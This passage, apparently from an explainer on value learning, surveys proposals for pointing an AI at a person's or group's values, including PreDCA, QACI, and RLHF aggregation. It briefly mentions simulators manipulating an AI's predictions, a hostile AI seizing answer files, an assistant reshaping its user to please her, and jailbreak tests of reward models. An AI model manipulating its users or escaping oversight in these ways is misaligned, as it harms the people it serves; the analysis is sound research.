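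Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, had a more basic objection. If correct reasoning gives a high probability to our living in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then we should believe it too, and a predictor that assigns that probability isn't under attack. He gave up part of this view after discussions at a conference on agent foundations. One commenter on the post prefers to consider predictors that use only programs below some limit on running time. Such a predictor still makes few mistakes compared with any efficient predictor, and it would exclude a program that had to simulate an entire universe step by step, although it might also exclude an accurate model of Ana. Another commenter suspects that the problem is in decision theory. A reasoner could grant that the simulators might exist and still refuse to do what they want, which would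 leave them with little reason to interfere.

The debate has continued since, and LessWrong's topic page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, collects posts on both sides. In the title of one post, Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but says it's "not a big deal". Christiano had already considered repairs in 2011. He thought a different measure of complexity or a narrower class of programs might remove some hazards, but he saw no general solution.

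### If the search does find her

Now suppose $H$ is a faithful model of Ana. LessWrong readers of Christiano's essay questioned whether an AI could use the definition, and asked what the modelled person would do in such a strange position.

One reader proposed replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original. The definition would then try every possible set of data until one matched, and would pick out exactly the same $H$. We would still be confident that Ana doesn't want the AI to torture anyone, but an AI that had only the fingerprint couldn't work that out. A pointer can therefore be exact and still be useless to a system with limited computing power, and the reader suspected that raw brain data would be nearly as opaque as the hash. Christiano answered that people have good models of each other, so the AI could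 borrow those or simply ask. The reader replied that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow anyone's reasoning, and that nobody knows how to ask about torture in terms both sides could understand.

Another reader thought the process might be chaotic. $H$ starts with nothing and must design a world to live in, so its first decisions will shape the person who makes the later ones. This is the path dependence of reflection again, and these surroundings would probably make it worse. Building a world might change Ana's character as much as an untested drug would. She might also create some attractive company and never get round to the task. The reader conceded that the result could still be "good enough". A third reader thought the job too hard for one person, who would have to create and organise a community of simulated colleagues and keep their values and her own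 from drifting. Christiano expected that a person would create comfortable surroundings and a community early on, but he accepted that values might change in other ways. For example, anyone who finds an infinitely fast computer on the desk will realise that the situation is hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

Even a perfect copy of Ana could cause trouble if she is partly selfish. The simulated Ana might tell the AI "look after me" and mean herself, so the Ana who sat for the recording would get nothing, even though she would have used the same words. The same reader noted that this problem affects any extrapolation that works through a hypothetical person.

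Another risk requires no attacker. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an essay partly inspired by Christiano's proposal, describes someone searching through all possible futures for one that satisfies their criteria. Unless the criteria capture everything that matters, some of the futures that satisfy them will be terrible but so seductive that anyone who inspects them closely gets drawn in. A person with unlimited computing power could easily run such a search.

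*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that technical choices, such as how long the simulation runs and whether the simulated person gets hungry, are decisions about values. Hunger makes people less charitable, but it may also be part of why they sympathise with others. The best reply to this argument, which the post itself raises, is that the right utility function may stand out so clearly that nearly every thinker eventually reaches it, whatever the starting point. The writer thinks this is possible but wouldn't risk the future on it.

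Christiano later preferred a different definition, because an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about the 2012 one, and because people in an infinitely powerful computer are so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions. His newer version asks what real people would say about their own future while living in the world under an AI's protection, and lets each of them pass the question on to a later and wiser person. Those people should be easier to predict. One objection is that the chain of delegation might lead to a very unlikely future, and an AI could gain power without understanding such a future. Christiano also pointed out that people far along the chain who discover that the AI did something bad early on may keep quiet, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future in which they don't exist.

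### Someone who could have prevented the AI

Kosoy's proposal uses no recording. She calls it PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. Its inputs are the AI's own code, its observations, a range of hypotheses about the universe, and a rough way of telling humans from other agents. For each hypothesis, the system does the following:

1. Work out which programs that universe runs, counting a human mind as a program.
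2. Work out which of the programs are agents, and what utility function each one has.
3. Find the *precursors*, which are the agents who could have prevented the AI from existing.
4. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because it probably describes a simulation run by somebody with an agenda.
5. Among the remaining precursors, select the humans, or one particular user, and act on their utility functions.

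The first step has the firmest foundations. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, that takes a hypothesis about physics and computation and returns the facts about computations that the physical world contains. They supply proofs of their results. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to a version of probability theory for reasoners who can't assign every event an exact probability.)

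For the second step, take an agent with policy $\pi_r$ and a candidate utility function $U$. Draw policies at random, and see what fraction would do at least as well as $\pi_r$ when scored by $U$. The candidate earns credit if that fraction is tiny, and loses credit for being complicated:

$$\text{credit}(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[V_U(\pi) \ge V_U(\pi_r)\right]}.$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$, $\xi$ is the distribution from which the random policies come, and $V_U(\pi)$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$. Suppose one random policy in a million would do as well as Ana at "getting to work on time". A candidate that takes 10 more bits to describe gets the same score only if random policies match her 1,024 times less often, or about one time in a billion. This penalty for longer descriptions prevents the system from explaining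 everything Ana does with an enormous list of special wishes. Ana doesn't have to be perfectly rational, only much better than chance. Kosoy suspects that an imperfect agent's utility function will be somewhat ambiguous, and thinks an arbitrary or cautious choice could resolve the ambiguity.

The third step tests whether an agent could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run. Ana passes, because she could have refused to install the assistant. The company's engineers also pass, and perhaps her brother does too, since he could have destroyed the laptop. Anyone whose existence depends on what the AI does fails. The assistant would therefore gain nothing by changing Ana to make her easier to please, because the changed Ana wouldn't count. PreDCA thus points to a past Ana and follows her later development only as far as that earlier Ana wanted it to.

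Kosoy points out a flaw in the test. If a hypothesis makes it certain that Ana installs the assistant, then "Ana refuses" contradicts the hypothesis, and the test gives no useful result. Kosoy suggests that the system also consider vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Ana's decision open.

To single out one user, Kosoy proposes looking for the causally nearest precursor. A hypothetical test would randomise the AI's actions and measure how much this affects what each agent perceives, then randomise each agent's actions and measure the effect on the AI. The user is the agent who completes this loop soonest. For example, Ana reads the assistant's words on a screen and her typing reaches it within seconds, while an engineer in another city sees a log file the next day. But if her brother is the first to try the assistant, the rule may well select him. And if the assistant's text goes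 through the message-drafting chatbot before any human reads it, the chatbot completes the loop first, and the system must rely on its classifier to exclude it.

Kosoy says she has no concrete plan for a good enough classifier. Soto, in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubts that a rough model of human cognition would be enough, because simulators with an agenda could make themselves resemble humans as closely as they needed to. Soto also argues that the first step doesn't do what the proposal requires. If one program looks for a proof that a formal system is consistent and another looks for a contradiction in it, they can't both succeed, so a universe that runs only one of them still contains information about the other. The bridge transform detects this information and may therefore count a program that nobody is running. This is a serious gap in a method that has to find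 a living person, and Soto thinks it comes from the basic design of the theory and would take a theoretical breakthrough to close.

Soto worries most about the number of hypotheses. The AI has to consider a huge range of them to find the true one, many will contain simulators, and PreDCA filters these out only approximately. Kosoy's partial answer relies on the causal loop between the user and the AI. A simulation that fools the AI must reproduce everything the AI observes, including its exchanges with Ana, so the simulators can't loosen that loop. Because they might still give themselves a tighter one, the rule would accept as a user every agent whose loop is tight enough to pass a threshold, not only the nearest agent. This would include Ana but might also include a simulator, and Kosoy thinks the filter in step 4 would probably still be needed. A questioner suggested that the simulators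 could make tiny changes where the AI isn't yet certain of the facts, perhaps by slightly slowing signals in Ana's brain. Kosoy replied that a slight delay would still leave Ana within the threshold. She was more concerned about a simulation that contains only a sketch of Ana too crude to register as an agent. The method might then need a definition of a "coarse-grained agent", unless any convincing sketch has to be an agent with much the same preferences.

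The size of the search doesn't discourage her, because cryptographers face a vast range of possible attacks and still design protocols that withstand all of them, given certain assumptions. She hopes for a similar theorem showing that an AI and a user who share a universe, observe each other closely and start from similar beliefs will come to agree. The AI could then never be deceived by a simulation that the user had good reason to reject. This is a conjecture, and its proof might be circular, because it might have to assume that the AI and the user already have similar utility functions.

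PreDCA as a whole is an outline, though its foundation has been proved. Despite the criticism, Soto calls it probably the most serious attempt to make something like coherent extrapolated volition workable. The wider research programme is still active, with calls for people to mentor posted in February 2025 and January 2026. These posts link to *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her running notes on the subject.

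### Someone who answered a file

Leake doubted that PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the part of a user's mind whose preferences we would want an AI to follow. The alternative, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), locates a piece of data and relies on the person to do the rest. With Ana as the user, it works like this:

1. Before the AI has any goal, its software fills a file with random data, about a gigabyte in Leake's illustration, and shows it to Ana. This file is the "question".
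2. Ana thinks for a day and saves a second file, the "answer".
3. A formula locates the question file within a mathematical description of the world.
4. The formula then describes the world as it would have been if the file had contained a real question, such as "What should the utility function be?"
5. The AI takes its goal from whatever the answer file would have contained in that case.

The random data works as a set of coordinates for finding Ana, and gives the AI no information about what she is like. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so the chance that another random file would match it is 1 in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Ana knows the plan in advance and would recognise a real question if she saw one. The work can also take more than a day, because her answer can be a formula that gives her notes to another hypothetical Ana and uses that Ana's reply. Thousands of days of work could accumulate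 this way, although each Ana would start with only the notes.

Leake and Persson, of the alignment organisation Orthogonal, turned this into mathematics. They use two functions. One, $f$, splits a state of the world $\omega$ into the file's contents $b$ and everything else, $\tau$. The other, $g$, puts a world back together with different contents $b'$:

$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau), \qquad f(g(b', \tau)) = (b', \tau) \text{ for every possible } b'.$$

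The second condition makes sure that the replacement changes only the file, but not that the functions have found the right file. They might pick out a backup that Ana never opens, or change the data on the disk after the old version has reached her screen. In either case, the "answer" to the new question would be whatever she wrote about the random data.

A simplicity prior chooses among the possible functions here too, but a different one. In a version that Leake and Persson suggest, a program of length $\ell$ that runs for $n$ steps has a weight proportional to

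$$\frac{1}{\left(2^{\ell}(n+1)\right)^2}.$$

If two programs run for the same time, one that is 10 bits shorter now gets $2^{20}$ times the weight, about a million, instead of 1,024. It loses this advantage if it takes about 1,024 times as many steps. The formula therefore penalises the kind of program the simulator argument requires, a short one that reaches the file through an immense calculation.

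Deliberate copies are a bigger threat than coincidences. One critic remarked that in a large enough multiverse, somebody somewhere is faking the whole scene for every possible file. Leake wasn't confident of having an answer, but suggested tying the reply to a unique cryptographic key. The later formalisation does something like this by requiring a genuine answer to carry a signature that takes a lot of computation to calculate from the answer and the question together. The question file must also fit between two large bodies of observations, one collected before it existed and one after. If several states of the world match, the formula gives priority to the closest in time, so that a copy made later doesn't count. Leake and Persson don't yet have a formal way to close one loophole, which is that the functions or the AI could calculate the signature themselves.

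Even if all this works, the formula has only found a file, and the system treats whatever turns the question into the answer as the intended person. In Ana's home, that might be her brother, if he opens the laptop first. If Ana lets the chatbot draft her reply, it will be partly the chatbot.

The hypothetical days can also go wrong. Critics imagined the user being hit by a truck, or spilling coffee on the keyboard so that the AI reads the gibberish as mathematics. Such accidents are rare on any one day, but the scheme may chain together a great many days. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 10,000 of them is about 37%, and for 100,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. Leake proposes putting slightly different versions of each question to 1,000 copies of the user and discarding garbled or missing replies. This should handle accidents like these. It helps less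 if somebody in a hypothetical world builds a hostile AI that takes over the answer file, which critics also imagined. Leake conceded that such an AI might take over all the copies.

A different objection to replacing the question is that the scheme has to consider stranger and stranger hypothetical worlds, and one commenter doubted that anybody knows how to define them properly. Leake replied that the mathematics might define them wrongly but would at least define them. The commenter would rather have the AI stay uncertain about the right definition and take human judgement into account, as it would with values.

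Leake and Persson believe that they have filled in most of the critical details. They give a set of definitions but no theorem showing that the formula finds the right file, and they leave some choices open, such as whether to average conflicting answers or use a bargaining rule. Another critic thought the effort was misplaced because nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that pursues a goal written as a formula. A defender agreed that nobody can yet train an AI to have an arbitrary goal, but thought it would still be progress to find a goal that would lead to a good future if an AI followed it.

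## When the entity is a group

Christiano's brain recording and Leake's answer file are each supposed to come from one person. Ana shares her account with her brother, so an assistant that treats the account's record as one person's has modelled a group by mistake. Designers can also choose a group on purpose, as Yudkowsky did when he proposed extrapolating the preferences of all humankind. They then know that the members differ and have to decide how much each one counts. When the group is modelled by mistake, nobody makes that decision, and whoever uses the account most gets most of the influence.

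### Two people on one account

Suppose Ana makes a share $w$ of the choices in some situation $x$ and her brother makes the rest. With enough data, a system that assumes a single user will learn the mixture

$$\pi_{\text{account}}(a \mid x) = w\,\pi_{\text{Ana}}(a \mid x) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{brother}}(a \mid x).$$

By the earlier measure of policy difference, the mixture's distance from Ana is $1-w$ times the distance between the siblings. If they differ by 0.9 and her brother makes a third of the choices, the mixture is 0.3 away from Ana and 0.6 away from him. The mixture is therefore never a worse prediction of what Ana will do than a model of her brother alone.

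Extrapolation can make the error more serious. Say Ana always orders the vegetarian meal on a flight because she objects to killing animals, and her brother always orders the beef. The mixture orders vegetarian two times in three. Read as one person's behaviour, this suggests somebody who doesn't mind meat and likes a change. Years of simulated reflection by that person might never touch on Ana's objection, although her own choices would have been strong evidence for it. (One person's moods can produce a mixture too, but that person can later think about all of them.)

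The mixture can also separate choices that belong together. Ana takes the night train and needs no hotel, while her brother flies in the evening before and books one. A system that learns the two choices separately will predict an evening flight with no hotel on two trips in nine (1/3 × 2/3), though neither of them has ever travelled that way. A model that learned the choices together could detect that flights and hotels go together in the record, which is a clue that the account has two users.

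With three users, the group's answers can contradict each other even though each member's own answers are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose Ana's mother joins the account and the family is considering a holiday. They should book it if they can afford it ($p$) and can all get the time off ($q$).

| | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ |
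|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Her brother | yes | no | no |
| Their mother | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most members of a group may believe they can afford a trip, and most may believe they can get the time off, yet most may deny that both are true. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules can also produce this inconsistency if they accept any consistent set of opinions from each member and treat all members and all propositions alike.

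A value learner that models the family as one person has to resolve the contradiction. It can trust the answers about money and time and book the holiday, or trust the answer about both together and not book it. Nothing in the majority's answers favours either choice, and booking would go against two of the three people.

### How pooled feedback becomes a vote

Companies that train chatbots combine people's choices on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, many people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their comparisons to score each answer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that score highly. The reward model usually gets no information about who made each comparison.

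Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but that the model doesn't see, such as who is answering. The standard method assumes a single utility function $\hat u$ and a person who chooses answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)} + e^{\hat u(b)}},$$

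and it looks for the utilities that best fit the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these utilities rank the answers by their *Borda count*, which comes from a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is, up to a constant scale, the sum of its chances of winning against each of the others:

$$B(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b).$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any utility. The result holds because, at the best fit, the wins the model predicts for an answer must add up to the wins it actually gets, so an answer with more total wins needs a higher utility.

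Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 60% of the votes and beats C by the same margin, so a majority prefers A to either alternative. The Borda counts are

- A: 0.6 against B + 0.6 against C = 1.2
- B: 0.4 against A + 1.0 against C = 1.4
- C: 0.4 against A + 0 against B = 0.4

and B wins. If you fit the standard model to these data, it predicts that B will beat A about 58% of the time, although A in fact wins 60% of those comparisons. The model's full ranking is B, A, C. Nobody in the group has that ranking.

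The outcome also depends on C, an answer that everybody ranks below B. Without C, A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. A also wins if C makes up less than a fifth of the answers the trainers sample for comparison. So whoever generates the options has some control over which preferences the system learns, even without changing any votes.

Voters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claim to rank C above B, the counts become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so their favourite, A, wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback have the same incentive to lie. Switching to another voting rule wouldn't remove every such problem, because no rule for three or more options is perfect. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* covers two classic theorems that explain why, Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

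A Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility by seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it raises average utility by 1.2 (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of users prefer not to see it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. CEV, which counts the strength of wishes as well as their number, might keep it in. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

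Pooled feedback doesn't always go wrong. If people's differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Ignoring strong preferences may also be good when they belong to fanatics. But developers may not know they have chosen a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine learning systems that aggregate many people's preferences, describes the formula that training minimises as an implicit aggregation rule. It points out that preference training can amount to a Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

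A model can learn to detect some of the mixing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, so the hidden context was which question people were answering, not who they were. In one version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data, and only 53% on both together. A developer could use a drop like that as a sign that a supposedly single source is several.

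The mixing also affected safety. The researchers tested ordinary reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. If a model instead predicts a range of scores for each answer, a cautious system could judge the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. In the best case, this lowered the rate to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary requests.

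### When an institution has aims of its own

Some groups can correctly be called single entities. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them. Sharing a password doesn't make Ana's family an agent, because no procedure connects one person's purchases with another's. A court or a company usually has such procedures, and the discursive dilemma shows how these procedures can give the group views that its members lack.

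Suppose a hospital board's rules require it to open a new ward if there is demand, staff and money for one. Its three members vote on each condition separately. One doubts the demand, another the staffing, and the third the money. Each condition passes two to one, so the board approves the ward, although each member believes that one of the conditions fails. If the board then borrows money, hires nurses and defends the plan to the press, you can predict its behaviour by assuming that it aims to open the ward, but a survey of its members would mislead you.

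This aim follows entirely from the members' votes and the board's rules. But no member has this aim, and it might remain even if all three were replaced.

Suppose Ana's company had told its assistant to serve the company and not Ana. The designers would have to decide whether to extrapolate the people who work there or the procedures the company uses to make decisions. The choice might not matter much for the hospital board, because once the members know the facts about demand, staff and money, they will agree on each condition, and the gap between the board and its members will close. The gap is harder to close if it comes from a charter. A foundation's charter may oblige it to preserve its capital forever, even if every trustee would rather spend the money on vaccines now. Better information about vaccines could strengthen the trustees' wish without changing the charter.

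### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

Designers who deliberately choose a group have to say who belongs to it. Bostrom discusses this choice of extrapolation base in *Superintelligence* (2014). Even "all of humanity" leaves hard cases, such as people with severe dementia, the dead and those not yet born. He mentions the option of starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated volition decide whether to admit anyone else.

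In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Moret argues that designers should include every sentient being from the start, including farmed and wild animals, and digital minds if any turn out to be sentient. He draws on the researcher Seth Baum's point that an AI can't work out for itself whose views count, how to identify them and how to combine them, because it needs those answers before it can begin. Designers therefore make a moral decision whether they include animals or leave them out.

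Moret compares standard CEV with two hypothetical proposals. One extrapolates only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI, and the other extrapolates only men. After enough reflection, the executive might care about everyone equally. Moret argues that we would still reject the proposal because there is a real chance that he wouldn't, and everyone else would then count only as far as he cared about them. Moret grants that either proposal might be better than giving the AI no human values at all. Under standard CEV, animals are in the same position as the people left out of the executive-only proposal.

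The usual reply is that human volition already accounts for animals. Moret attributes versions of this reply to Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If animals deserve concern, people who knew more and thought longer would presumably want the AI to protect them. Many people already care about animals, and an AI that considers the long term could act on that concern better than we do. Russell adds that it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than humans do.

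Moret answers that human partiality could survive reflection. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and animals are further from us than any human stranger is. He also treats factory farming as evidence, because if men had kept women in such conditions for a trivial benefit, we would have much less confidence in extrapolating only men's preferences. The stakes could be very large, since a civilisation that spreads through space might take wild animals with it or run huge numbers of simulated minds, many of which could suffer.

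The disagreement over whether to include animals in the group depends mostly on why people tolerate factory farming. If they tolerate it because of ignorance, habit and the price of meat, extrapolating their preferences should remove that tolerance, and it makes little difference whether the designers include animals. But if people would remain indifferent to animals after any amount of thought, the designers' choice matters enormously.

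Including animals raises its own problem, because it is unclear what a hen would want if it knew more and thought faster. With enough knowledge it would no longer be much like a hen. One way around this is to give weight to an animal's interests, such as avoiding pain, without extrapolating its wishes. When quoting Baum, Moret leaves room for this by adding "morally relevant interests" to Baum's references to people's views. He also presents his case as one strong reason among others, and allows that practical considerations might outweigh it.

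### Combine first or extrapolate first

Once the designers have settled on the members, they can run the remaining steps in either order. If $C$ is a rule for combining people and $E$ is the extrapolation procedure, the system could compute

$$C\big(E(\pi_1), \dots, E(\pi_n)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad E\big(C(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)\big).$$

With the formula on the left, each person reflects and the system then combines the results. With the one on the right, the system combines people's current preferences and then extrapolates from the combination.

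Extrapolating each person's views before combining them can give the opposite answer from combining them first. In the earlier toy model of reflection, settled views lie at 0 and 1, and each round of thought pushes a person away from the midpoint. Suppose three people start at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9. If each reflects separately, they end at 0, 0 and 1, and the majority view is 0. If the system averages their starting views first, the one strong opinion raises the average to 0.6, which is above the midpoint, and reflection carries it to 1.

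Whether the system combines people's preferences before or after reflection makes no difference if it averages them and reflection shrinks or stretches every distance from a fixed point by the same factor. The order matters when people are near a dividing line or when the system combines their preferences by a vote.

Extrapolating each person's preferences before combining them helps when people disagree because they believe different things. Ana's family would resolve its dilemma by checking the bank balance and asking their employers for leave. A system that combines first has to extrapolate from the contradictory majority opinions, a set that nobody in the family holds. But people who reflect separately don't influence each other. Yudkowsky's condition that they mature together would make reflection and combination parts of one process. That is probably closer to how people change their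 minds, but it also lets persuasive members sway the others.

Neither order guarantees agreement about basic goals. Some differences are harmless, since a person who enjoys pain needn't want everyone else to feel it. Differences are harder to reconcile when people have opposing wishes about how everyone should live.

### Pointing at what people share

Another approach avoids most of the need to combine people's preferences. A recent LessWrong post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, proposes defining "human values" as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have as a social species. The AI would then extrapolate from a shared psychology instead of a list of people, so replacing Ana with her brother would not change whose values it was modeling.

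However, the definition leaves many questions open. The post describes evolved moral intuitions as a *partial ordering*: they rank some pairs of outcomes but not others. They clearly rule out killing everyone and favour fairness, but they don't settle how much individual freedom to give up for social cohesion, and different societies can reasonably answer that differently. Many utility functions fit the ordering, so something else has to determine which one to use.

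The post concludes that every human should count, and pets to some extent, because humans evolved to treat members of their own group fairly and trade now connects nearly everyone. It excludes AI systems because people build them and can shape what they want, but it would include a human mind copied into a computer. Moret would reject both the weak position this gives wild animals and the exclusion of any AI that can suffer.

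One commenter objects that evolution also gave us ambition and a taste for dominance, which nobody should want to copy into an AI. The commenter also thinks that evolved fairness extends to "my tribe", and that concern for all humans is a late and unusual development. This seems to be a serious problem for the argument that everyone counts, which relies on treating the whole world as one tribe. The post's author replies that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share, not the points on which they disagree. The author also accepts that evolutionary psychology is immature and contains many stories that nobody has tested properly.

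The proposal also still requires extrapolation. People evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and in a modern city the same tastes cause diabetes. When asked whether an AI should respect such preferences, the author falls back on something like CEV, though perhaps without taking the process to its limit.

### What changes when the people change

Several research teams have measured how much it matters whose feedback a system receives. They studied people's present reactions to chatbot answers, not their extrapolated preferences.

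*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Participants rated competing answers from 1 to 100. When the researchers ranked the models using random samples of 100 participants, the order near the top varied widely between samples. The ranking also changed by region. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model dropped seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. These shifts probably overstate the effect of culture, since most regions contained only a few countries, and all participants used English.

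The PRISM researchers then let different samples of people choose one model for everybody and checked how others had rated it. Small samples were more likely than large ones to pick a model with a low average rating. Samples from a single group tended to choose models that suited outsiders less well. In the US data, for example, women and non-binary people were generally worse off when only men chose. The averages could hide this. When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the US population was, if anything, higher than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one in the US had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three random competitors.

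PRISM involved a choice among finished models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing whose preferences a model learns, because it trained models on different people's feedback. The study collected 27,375 ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, Black participants rated the answers 44% higher than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did.

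Ali and colleagues then trained seven small and medium-sized models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and white participants' ratings gave a 4.7-point advantage over Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, women's ratings gave a 3.4-point advantage over men's. The differences are modest and come from one subject area.

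Ali and colleagues found that how ratings were combined had a larger effect. Training on every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, and members of the same demographic group often disagreed with each other too. "Liberals" or "women" therefore refers to a group whose members' preferences still have to be combined, and treating that group as one person repeats the mistake with the shared account.

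Changing the people may also seem to have little effect because the answers they choose from are so alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four answers that reflected different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone who has suffered a loss. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

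If a developer asks one of these models for four answers in the usual way, the set includes an answer with traditional values only about 15% of the time. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. If they never see such an answer, a religious person and a secular person may make identical choices, so their measured policy difference is zero even though they want different things.

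Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn particular values from the two kinds of answer set. Training on ordinary sets barely changed the models, while models trained on the varied sets beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge made the choices in this experiment instead of human participants, so the results show what a system can learn from the data but don't measure the effect of replacing one group of people with another. The team released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that a single answer per prompt would hide.

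Developers who can see that disagreement don't have to reduce it to one set of preferences. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into clusters and learn a policy for each. They assume that people mostly agree on what a value such as safety means and differ in how much weight they give it. The algorithm assigns each person to the cluster that best predicts their choices, adjusts each cluster's weights to fit its members, and repeats both steps.

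So far the method has worked only with simulated agents. In a firefighting task, 15 agents differed in how they weighed professional rules against saving lives no matter what. The learned clusters matched about 97% of an agent's preferences between possible courses of action, compared with 92% for an earlier method. In a driving task with 28 agents and three values, the figures were 91% and 89%. The algorithm tended to merge similar agents. It usually found four clusters among the firefighters, who had five different sets of weights, and four to six among the drivers, who had fourteen.

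A method like this might distinguish the two siblings who use Ana's account and give each a separate policy. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues know which agent gave each answer, and the account's record contains no names. The assistant would first have to work out which choices came from the same person, perhaps by assuming that each short session had only one user. That assumption fails if Ana's brother takes over the laptop partway through a session.

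## When the entity is an AI model or another non-person

Even if the assistant could separate Ana's choices from her brother's, part of the record would come from neither of them. A chatbot drafts many of Ana's messages, and her mail program sends an automatic reply when she is away. The assistant may not notice that these aren't a person's choices, because it judges its model by how well the model predicts the record. Software is often easier to predict than people are, and a model of the automatic reply could be right every time.

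A value learner that can predict some behaviour still has to work out what the behaviour is for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this, however much of it the system sees.

### One policy, three sets of wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function and a planner, neither of which an observer can see. The reward function, $R$, gives a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. The planner, $p$, turns the reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's skill, haste and bias. A planner and reward function together fit an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To keep the mathematics simple, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that each policy picks a single action in each situation and that the observer already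 knows the policy perfectly.

For any policy at all, at least three pairs fit:

- A perfect planner, which always takes the action with the highest reward, with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
- A perfectly anti-rational planner, which always takes the action with the lowest reward, with the opposite reward function, $-R_\pi$.
- An indifferent planner, which carries out $\pi$ whatever the reward function is, with a reward of 0 for everything.

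Take Ana's automatic reply. If a message arrives while she is on leave, the script answers it. If she is at work, the script does nothing. The three pairs assign these rewards:

| Situation | Action | Perfect planner | Anti-rational planner | Indifferent planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on leave | reply | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ana on leave | stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana at work | reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
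| Ana at work | stay silent | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three predict the script's behaviour perfectly. But a system that served the first reward function would make sure the replies went out, one that served the second would try to stop them, and one that served the third would have no reason to do anything. The indifferent planner is surely the right description of a script, but it fits any reward function equally well, even one that rewards world peace.

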